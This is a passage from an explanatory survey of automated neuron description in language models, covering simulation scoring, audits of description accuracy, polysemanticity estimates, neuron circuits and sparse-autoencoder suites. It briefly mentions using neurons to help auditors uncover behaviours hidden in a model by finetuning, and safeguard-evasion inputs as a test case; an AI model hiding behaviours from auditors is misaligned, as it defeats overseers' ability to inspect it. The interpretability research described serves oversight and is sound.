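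$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, since only the pattern matters.

The test uses ten excerpts, five on which the neuron fires strongly and five chosen at random. Most neurons fire so rarely that random text alone would contain hardly any firings to predict.

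Here is an invented example with one excerpt of each kind. The description is "words about the weather".

| | Heavy | rain | fell | all | night | The | bank | opens | at | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 1.2. The top of the fraction is 81 − 14.4 = 66.6 and the bottom is 90 − 14.4 = 75.6, so the score is 0.88.

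Now suppose the neuron fires on rain but never on snow, which makes the description too broad. If the random excerpt had been "Fresh snow covered the road", the simulator would have predicted perhaps 9 on "snow", and the score would have dropped to 0.57. But random excerpts rarely mention snow, so the description will usually still score 0.88.

Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard. The test replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's predictions change compared with when the neuron's average replaces the real activations. This took too much computation to do for every neuron, and the team found the correlation a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people prefer descriptions with higher scores.

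### The run over GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Their descriptions scored 0.151 on average. Since the score is a correlation, squaring it shows that the simulated activations account for only about 2% of the variance in the real ones. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting.

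Scores were lower in later layers, and the 1,000 best-described neurons were mostly in the early layers. Scores also fell steeply as the model under study got larger, which OpenAI suggested might be because later layers are harder to explain.

The low average could mean that GPT-4 described the neurons badly or that the neurons have no short description. There is some evidence for both. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, but according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the human ones scored poorly too. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler prompt formats, which helped when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions but made no significant difference overall with GPT-4.

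The best evidence that neurons are part of the problem comes from a search for other directions in layer 10. The search started from a random direction and alternated between generating a description with GPT-4 and adjusting the direction to fit the simulated activations better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Optimising the score directly inflates the 0.718, but the gap is large.

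Even a low score is hard to interpret. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reanalyzed 400 of the neurons and found that GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. A rule that ignores the description, and predicts the same activation for every token in the five strongest excerpts and zero elsewhere, averaged 0.227. In the invented example, the equivalent rule scores 0.44 by separating the rain excerpt from the bank excerpt. GPT-4 could not have used the rule directly, because it was not shown which excerpts were the strongest. Still, a score of 0.2 is weak evidence that a description picks out the right tokens.

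The descriptions do contain some information. Chen also ran a newer commercial model, Jev, as the simulator. It averaged 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 after he shuffled them among the neurons.

Human raters can also be too generous. In Lee and colleagues' study, five coauthors rated descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original run, and gave GPT-4's descriptions about 4.4 out of 5. When GPT-3.5 simulated neurons from the same group, the average score was only 0.23. The weaker simulator must explain part of this gap. But the raters judged each description against a display of the neuron's activations, and a description can seem to fit that display but still predict poorly on new text.

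OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may respond to many distinct things, or to one thing that people have no word for. It also noted that the descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, not its effect. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, could be causing later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Because descriptions only summarise correlations, even a high-scoring description may fail on unusual text.

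### Errors in the best-scoring descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the descriptions of 300 neurons picked at random from the catalogue's top-scoring neurons, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

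To test the first half of the claim, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. The neuron fired on 64% of these sentences (the precision). To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. Only 50% did (the recall). The researchers also checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

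A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

Any activation above zero counted as firing, however weak. This lowers recall, because GPT-4 was shown only each neuron's strongest examples and had no chance to describe the weak ones. It also raises precision, because even a faint response to a matching phrase such as "Thursday" counted as a success. Over a third of the matching phrases still produced no activation, so the precision figure is stronger evidence against the descriptions than the recall figure.

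Within this group, descriptions with higher scores from GPT-4 were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). The group covers only scores from 0.8 to 1, so a strong relationship would have been hard to see, but the result means that picking only the highest scores would not have helped.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half the description is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

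They also tested whether the neurons have the effects that their descriptions suggest. For example, given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about the year 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which appear in about 80,000 of the descriptions. In each test, they intervened on progressively larger groups of neurons.

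Except on numbers, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fire on the relevant words had much larger effects, so the descriptions were a poor guide to the useful neurons. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. This alone would not make the descriptions wrong, because a concept could be spread over hundreds of neurons that all fire as described.

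Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". One description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

### Every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

In October 2024 the research group Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of a much more capable model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). This cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Transluce kept the explain-and-simulate method but trained both of the models that carry it out.

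To train the describer, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 random neurons. They scored the candidates by simulation and trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the highest-scoring ones. The trained describer then wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the model under study, and the highest-scoring candidate for each neuron went into the catalogue.

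Choosing among many candidates matters because their quality varies. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best was a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB". Another, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08.

The simulator was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the team trained to predict real activations from a description. The first round of training used randomly chosen candidate descriptions, and the second used those that the first-round simulator scored highest.

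Because this model has gated MLP layers, the team collected separate examples and generated separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations, for a total of 917,504 descriptions. One neuron's most positive activations are on text about the east, such as the East Coast and the Eastern Sierra, while its most negative ones are on text about the Pacific Northwest. A describer given only the most positive activations would miss the second group and its relation to the first, which is easy to see when the descriptions are side by side.

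Four people also tried writing descriptions, and the one who scored best, an author of the report, then described 100 random neurons. This expert saw the same examples as the machine and could revise each description after seeing its score. On new text, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

That comparison favours the machine in two ways. It had 25 attempts at each neuron while the expert averaged three, and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. To address the second problem, the team repeated the scoring with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator. The machine still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. Its descriptions therefore seem about as good as those of an expert who spends three or four minutes on each neuron.

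The same descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other, so the absolute scores mean little. We also can't use them to measure how much better this catalogue is than the one for GPT-2 XL, because Transluce scored its descriptions on 20 strongly activating excerpts and 5 random ones, while OpenAI used five of each, and the two projects used different models and text.

The average score also followed a different pattern across layers, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising again, so later layers are not always harder to describe. In several layers the scores formed two clusters, which suggests some neurons suit a short description and others don't.

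Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, describes only the strongest activations, while the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on weaker ones. They found neurons labelled as being about the Bible that were active on unrelated text. They also worried that a trained simulator could learn to reward patterns in the wording that mean nothing to a human reader.

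### Describers since 2025

Newer methods mostly drop the assumption that each neuron has one meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several language model agents. One writes a broad description from a neuron's strongest examples, another breaks it into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. A last agent rewrites each group's description, checks how well the new version predicts the real activations, and repeats the process. Most of the gains come in the first five rounds.

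They tested selected layers of three open models. Neurons had between two and six meanings on average, and the descriptions scored from 0.39 to 0.66. The rewriting accounted for about 0.05 to 0.10 of those scores. The number of meanings is less reliable than the scores because it comes from grouping the words of the descriptions. This grouping could count one meaning twice if the first agent described it in two very different ways.

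Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split neurons into directions using their weights. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the model's next-token scores gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. A neuron with a single clear concept tends to have a few very large numbers and many small ones. This pattern has high kurtosis, the property also used in the search for GPT-2 components. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a high-kurtosis direction close to the neuron's weights, sets aside the tokens that stand out, and searches again. After 50 rounds, the directions together nearly rebuild the original weights.

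A language model then describes each direction from its top tokens and some activating text, and combines these descriptions into one for the whole neuron. In head-to-head comparisons, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions made with Transluce's approach. This is good evidence that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly leave out much of what it does.

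The individual parts are still often wrong. In a test of these parts, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a description and 40 that did not. The description passed if the neuron fired significantly more on the first set. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. This test is easier than the one in Huang and colleagues because the neuron doesn't have to fire on every matching sentence.

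Some agents run their own experiments to narrow descriptions that are too broad. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an early example for image models from 2024. It can generate a picture, edit it, measure how the neuron's activation changes, and use the result to choose its next experiment. For artificial neurons with known correct labels, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those people wrote with the same tools.

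*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent that directs other agents in a similar loop of testing and refinement, but for features from sparse autoencoders in language models. Such an agent could test the invented weather neuron with a sentence about snow, see that the neuron doesn't fire, and narrow the description to rain. OpenAI found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the descriptions raised their scores.

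The more careful methods have covered far fewer neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons in each of four layers. Liu and colleagues say the cost of repeated rewriting may rule out describing every neuron in a large model.

Checking the existing descriptions would take fewer tokens than replacing them. Twenty test sentences for each of Transluce's 917,504 descriptions would come to about 18 million sentences, or around 370 million tokens at 20 tokens each, compared with the 595 million that Transluce's describer wrote. This would measure precision for the whole catalogue. Measuring recall would take more work, because it requires searching ordinary text for each neuron's firings, including the weak ones, and judging whether the description fits them.

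## Audits and interventions that test whether a neuron has one job

A catalogue of every neuron is practical only if most entries can be short. Long entries would also make it harder to combine neurons into meaningful circuits, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

The machine-written catalogues of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have a short description for every neuron, but many of the descriptions fit badly. Either the describers did a poor job, or many neurons have no accurate short description. In 2026 several groups tried to find out which. Some audited samples of neurons, while others intervened on the models by deleting activations, replacing them with predicted ones, or pushing neurons far beyond their normal range.

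### Two poles for every neuron

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In a gated MLP layer, every neuron has a positive pole and a negative one, because it multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first factor is the gate. SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, but it never drops below −0.28, so a neuron usually needs an open gate (a positive $g \cdot x$) to fire strongly. The sign of the activation then comes from $u \cdot x$. If $g \cdot x$ is 3, the activation is 11.4 when $u \cdot x$ is 4 and −11.4 when it is −4. If $g \cdot x$ is −3, the same two values of $u \cdot x$ give only −0.6 and 0.6.

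A neuron's positive and negative poles can respond to different text. One Llama neuron, for example, responds to the American east at one extreme and the Pacific Northwest at the other. Listing each pole separately doubles the length of the catalogue, but it avoids labelling a neuron polysemantic just because its two poles have different jobs.

### The estimate for Qwen3-32B

From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If the same proportions held in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 64,000 of its 917,504 poles would need a two-part entry, and between 18,000 and 37,000 would have no good entry.

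By contrast, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable under the most generous measure in OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started. The two numbers come from different models and standards, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress.

The 90% figure depends heavily on how many weak activations the auditor counts. One neuron fires most strongly on the Titanic, and more weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the time. Another fires on Donald Trump and, more weakly, on MAGA hats and people connected with him. In Cammarata's experience, counting weaker activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a neuron uninterpretable. But a catalogue entry must list those related things if it has to predict the weak firings, so lowering the threshold makes the entry longer.

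How the threshold is set also matters. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 20, and it goes above 10 on one token in 10,000. An auditor who reads everything above half the maximum sees only those rare tokens. An auditor who reads the top 3% of tokens sees 299 weaker activations for each of them, and may well conclude that the neuron has no single job. Cammarata prefers to rely on each neuron's own range of activation and is wary of one standard for all neurons. This is sensible for studying a single neuron, but it makes a percentage over many neurons hard for others to reproduce.

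Whether a neuron has one job also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages could have one or two. Some jobs also look unrelated only because of the tool. The Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated firings often came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says that a closer look at such cases almost always turns up something similar. In the small samples he has examined more carefully, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

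These corrections are plausible, but they all move the figure in the same direction. People are good at finding links between things, so an auditor who expects a neuron to make sense may find a link that the model doesn't use. A useful control would mix in sets of passages from several different neurons, without telling the auditor, and count how often those sets also seem to reflect one job.

Cammarata calls the estimate a broad pointer and says he kept it partly because early reviewers felt lost without a number. He found similar results in dense models (in which every neuron processes every token) and in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. The estimate is encouraging as a rough guide to how many neurons could have a sensible first line in a catalogue, but it does not measure how often that line would predict the neuron's firing.

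### How a neuron acquires related jobs

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it first detected, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

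Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" in its examples and might think the pair was arbitrary. On the superposition account, it would be, because the network would have put both in one neuron simply because they don't interfere. Recursive generalization predicts a chain of small steps between them. *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper Cammarata worked on, included an early version of this idea, but he had not yet watched neurons grow. He now says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the messy deep layers of a retrained InceptionV1.

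If this is right, entries become easier to understand but not much shorter. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" could not predict that it fires on "do it yourself", so an accurate entry still has to include every branch. Confirming that the branches grew from one another requires saved copies of the model from different points in training, which developers often don't release.

### Deleting the weakest activations

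A month after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers consist of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The team deleted the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run of the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that rise lowers the geometric average probability of the correct next token by nearly 6%.

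Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's effect on later layers comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weak activations have been a problem for catalogue makers since the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors, and this is the best evidence so far that a description can skip most of them and lose little. But the result is an average over text, and a small average effect could hide a large one on some rare kind of text. The experiment also keeps the exact values of the remaining activations, so it doesn't test whether anyone can describe them.

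The 92.2% also excludes the "shared" expert, which processes every token and which the team left untouched. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the rule keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts chosen for each token, but about 18% of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

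inneratom-ai then repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. For each one, the study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and looked for the smallest share of neurons that stayed within it. In all four dense families the share fell as the models got larger. In Gemma 3, a family from Google, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

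| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This result is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had a perfectly clear job. But it limits how useful a finished catalogue would be. To account for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model to this standard, a reader would have to consult 286,000 entries, or nearly three million words at ten words per entry. Short entries are therefore not enough to make a large model readable, and the problem gets worse with model size in every family tested.

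### Whether experts make neurons look cleaner

The results of Tigges and colleagues may depend on the model they chose. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are much less polysemantic than neurons in dense ones. The proposed reason is that the router sends each expert only a subset of related tokens, so the expert's neurons have fewer chances to fire on anything unrelated.

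That could be a real simplification of the neurons, or a by-product of measuring them on tokens the router has already sorted. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which means much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the current token, so the same explanation may not apply there.

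Cammarata, however, found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar. The disagreement matters for a catalogue because, if the router's sorting of tokens explains the cleanness, an entry for an expert neuron holds only for the tokens that reach it. A description that ignores the router will then predict many firings that never happen.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by their role

Audits usually judge whether a neuron has one job by comparing the texts that make it fire. Because texts that seem unrelated may still require the same computation, Tigges and colleagues instead compared firings by their connections to other neurons. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped firings with similar connections into clusters, which they call modes.

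On this criterion, two firings belong to the same mode if they involve the same neurons, even when their topics are quite different, so two firings on the same word can belong to different modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. When several modes mattered, there were few enough to describe. For example, one neuron is about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

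The number of modes is a better guide to how long an entry should be than an auditor's sense of what is related, because it is based on how the network uses each firing. But the number still depends on how finely the method divides the connections, and weighting modes by their effect favours short entries. If the tornado mode accounted for 2% of the Colorado neuron's effect, an entry that mentioned only Colorado would be 98% right by this measure, but it wouldn't help someone trying to explain an answer about tornadoes.

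Liu and colleagues reached a much higher count for a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. In its fifth layer, before the rewriting step, their method divided each neuron into about five meanings on average. They grouped descriptions by wording rather than grouping the neurons' connections. Both counts could be correct, because a neuron might respond to five kinds of text and do the same thing in response to each. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

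### Predicting firings from the description

The most direct test of a catalogue entry is to ask someone who has never seen the neuron to predict from the entry what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then gave the descriptions to a judge model.

The judge was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages in which a neuron fires from random text. This test is easy because random passages seldom contain near misses, such as a passage about Utah for the Colorado neuron, so a description that is too broad can still do well. The error rate would also matter more in ordinary use. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, the judge will flag more than 50 wrong passages for every right one.

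Simulation is harder, because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The team deleted a neuron's activations, inserted the simulated ones where the neuron fires strongly, and measured how much of the damage to the model this undid. The simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone in this way. Suppose, for example, that deleting a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible restoration would undo 0.008 of that. Undoing 73% of the 0.008 would lower the loss by about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase.

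Even allowing for the different measures, this is much better than the 2023 catalogue of GPT-2 XL, whose simulated activations accounted for about 2% of the variance in the real ones. Putting the description's predictions into the model also tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model uses. A full catalogue would have to pass a stricter test. The score measures the effect of losing and restoring a single neuron, and errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up if descriptions replaced thousands at once.

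In a third test, a language model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Like feature visualization in InceptionV1, this confirms that the description identifies something that causes the neuron to fire. The text also can't have come from the examples the agents had read. But neither method tests what causes weaker firings.

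Goodfire published an online atlas of neurons with the paper. The test scores measure how well descriptions work for the neurons the team tested, not how much of the model has a reliable entry.

### Describing neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons output. Their figure of about 1% or less is the share of sampled cases in which a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once, whatever made it fire. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel needs an entry with two unrelated parts if it is described by its inputs, but only one word if it is described by its output.

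They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a catalogue could use one vocabulary for outputs in different layers. They also switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A reader would therefore usually have to collect a fact from many catalogue entries, each of which makes sense separately.

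In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful for safety work on open models. They chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and a readout of what they add to the output. They used a Claude agent for some of the choices and a simple similarity search for others. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that finetuning had hidden in a model.

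This is a clear improvement on what Huang and colleagues found in 2023, when GPT-2 XL neurons chosen by their descriptions mostly had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. The improvement probably comes partly from choosing neurons by output as well as by input. But a search for neurons that suit a purpose needs only some accurate entries, and can succeed even if most of the others in the catalogue are wrong.

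### Pushing every neuron in one model

Most of these tests used samples of neurons. The website *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, though only for one question. Its makers asked the model "Who are you?" once with each neuron pushed up and once with it pushed down, then had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the replies. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

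To push a neuron, the method adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $v$ is the output vector and $r$ is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. $\alpha$ starts at 1.25 and drops in steps to 0.5 if the reply is incoherent. The first push is therefore longer than the vector it is added to, and even the weakest is half as long. A neuron is one of 12,288 in its layer and would normally contribute far less. The replies therefore show a direction's effect when it dominates everything else, which may have little to do with the neuron's ordinary job.

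The site's makers reran 580 clear personas with the prompts batched in three different ways, and 536 reproduced. No person has checked the labels. The site covers every neuron but gives very little information about each. It could still be useful for finding neurons to study, because it records an effect for each one, while most automated descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire.

### Circuits made of neurons

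If neurons have clear jobs, it should be possible to build small circuits from them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

The researchers scored each neuron by how much its activation changed between the two sentences, multiplied by how strongly a change in that activation affects the preference for one verb over the other. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and replaced all other activations with their averages over the dataset. With $m$ for the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs,

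$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every activation is at its average. If the difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged, and 3.8 with only the circuit working, the circuit is 95% faithful. The team also ran the test in reverse. Averaging out only the circuit should destroy the preference, since otherwise the model has another way of doing the task.

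About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score on both tests, and neuron circuits were as sparse as those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features because they represented the MLP layer by its output, where the axes have no special meaning, instead of by the neurons' activations, and because they used a noisier method for scoring importance. The first choice alone made the circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues used a scoring method that treats the model as linear around each input and needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten. They ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

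Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no activation unexplained, because their activations make up the whole layer. An SAE dictionary does leave some unexplained, and the comparison allowed SAE circuits to include this error as a node. A second task requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The team found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and steering those groups changed the answer.

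inneratom-ai found 170,000 neurons per token for the largest Granite model, compared with 200 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, but the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues tested only which of two verb forms the model rates as more likely, and the averages they inserted preserve whatever the sentences in the dataset have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. inneratom-ai set activations to zero on ordinary text and required the whole prediction to be preserved. A reader may therefore need only a few hundred entries to answer a precise question, but hundreds of thousands to account for everything the model does on a token.

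A sparse circuit also doesn't prove that its neurons have one job. A neuron could have a clear role in subject–verb agreement and do something unrelated when the model processes a recipe. The main result for a catalogue is that dictionaries no longer have a demonstrated advantage over neurons in the size of these circuits.

### Why the whole model might still be unclear

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that there is something like superposition in the residual stream, which has much more need to compress, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. One piece of evidence is that VPD, a method that divides a model's weights into components, found fewer working components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If that holds generally, a list of neurons would be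 long enough for the MLP layers, and researchers would need features only for the residual stream.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Cammarata's essay, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, but some researchers were much less impressed by the case for clean neurons. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

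Hilton's 0.01% is better read as a judgement than a measurement, but it can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%. Cammarata estimated how many neurons have a clear job, while the workings of a model also include how neurons affect one another. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each of 36 layers, which makes about 95 billion pairs in which one neuron can directly affect a later one. A catalogue with a perfect entry for each of the 442,368 neurons would not describe most of those pairs.

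The weights alone also don't reliably show which units affect each other. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfect features would have to communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so unrelated units can have a large weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found many connections that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features never fired together. Neurons should have the same problem, since they read from and write to the same stream.

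Tigges and colleagues avoid much of this problem by tracing the connections that matter on real text, but their results then depend on which text they use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this objection to both Goodfire publications and lists inputs on which neurons might behave differently, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These are also the inputs on which people would most like to predict what a model will do. A neuron with one job on ordinary web pages could have a second job on them, just as the Colorado neuron would seem to have no tornado mode in text that never mentions tornadoes.

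## Dictionaries for every layer of open language models

A list of neurons leaves out the residual stream, which needs a separate dictionary for each layer. Since 2024 several groups have released dictionaries for every layer of open models much larger than GPT-2 small. Among the resources outsiders can download, these sets of dictionaries come closest to a feature catalogue of a whole modern language model.

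### What a suite contains

A suite can cover up to four sites in each layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP layer's output, the residual stream after both, and the MLP layer's computation, which requires a transcoder instead of an SAE. At each site, the makers choose one or more widths (the number of features in the dictionary) and sparsity levels (how many features are active on an average token).

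He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, covered all four sites in all 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and they trained one dictionary with 8 times that many features and one with 32 times that many at every site:

$$32 \times 4 \times 2 = 256 \text{ dictionaries}$$

$$32 \times 4 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072) = 20{,}971{,}520 \text{ features}$$

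The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so this is about 46 features for every neuron.

A few months earlier, Google DeepMind had released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of SAE dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. It covers three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models. The 9B model has two dictionaries of different widths at each site, or 252 across its 42 layers, with 18.6 million features in all. The 2B model has another 156 dictionaries and 6.4 million features. Extra dictionaries for selected layers, a few of them about a million features wide, bring the total to 431 dictionaries and 33.9 million features. The largest model, with 27B parameters, has dictionaries for only three of its 46 layers.

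Those totals count each combination of model, layer, site and width once. The team released SAEs at several sparsity levels for each combination, more than 2,000 in all.

The choice of what to count matters even more for the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters. Every layer has 12 SAEs, covering three sites at two widths (16,384 and 262,144) and two sparsity levels. Every layer also has eight transcoders, one with and one without an extra linear path from input to output for each combination of width and sparsity. The 27B model has 62 layers, so it has 1,240 single-layer dictionaries with 173 million features, before counting the extra ones for selected layers. The chat version has its own set, which doubles this to 345 million. Counting each site and width once for one version, as in the Gemma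 Scope total, gives 69 million.

In 2026 most of the new suites were for Alibaba's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covered every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only the residual stream. Its listed releases total 544 dictionaries and 37 million features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but for Qwen3-8B it covered only the residual stream in the first nine layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 with 163,840 features each.

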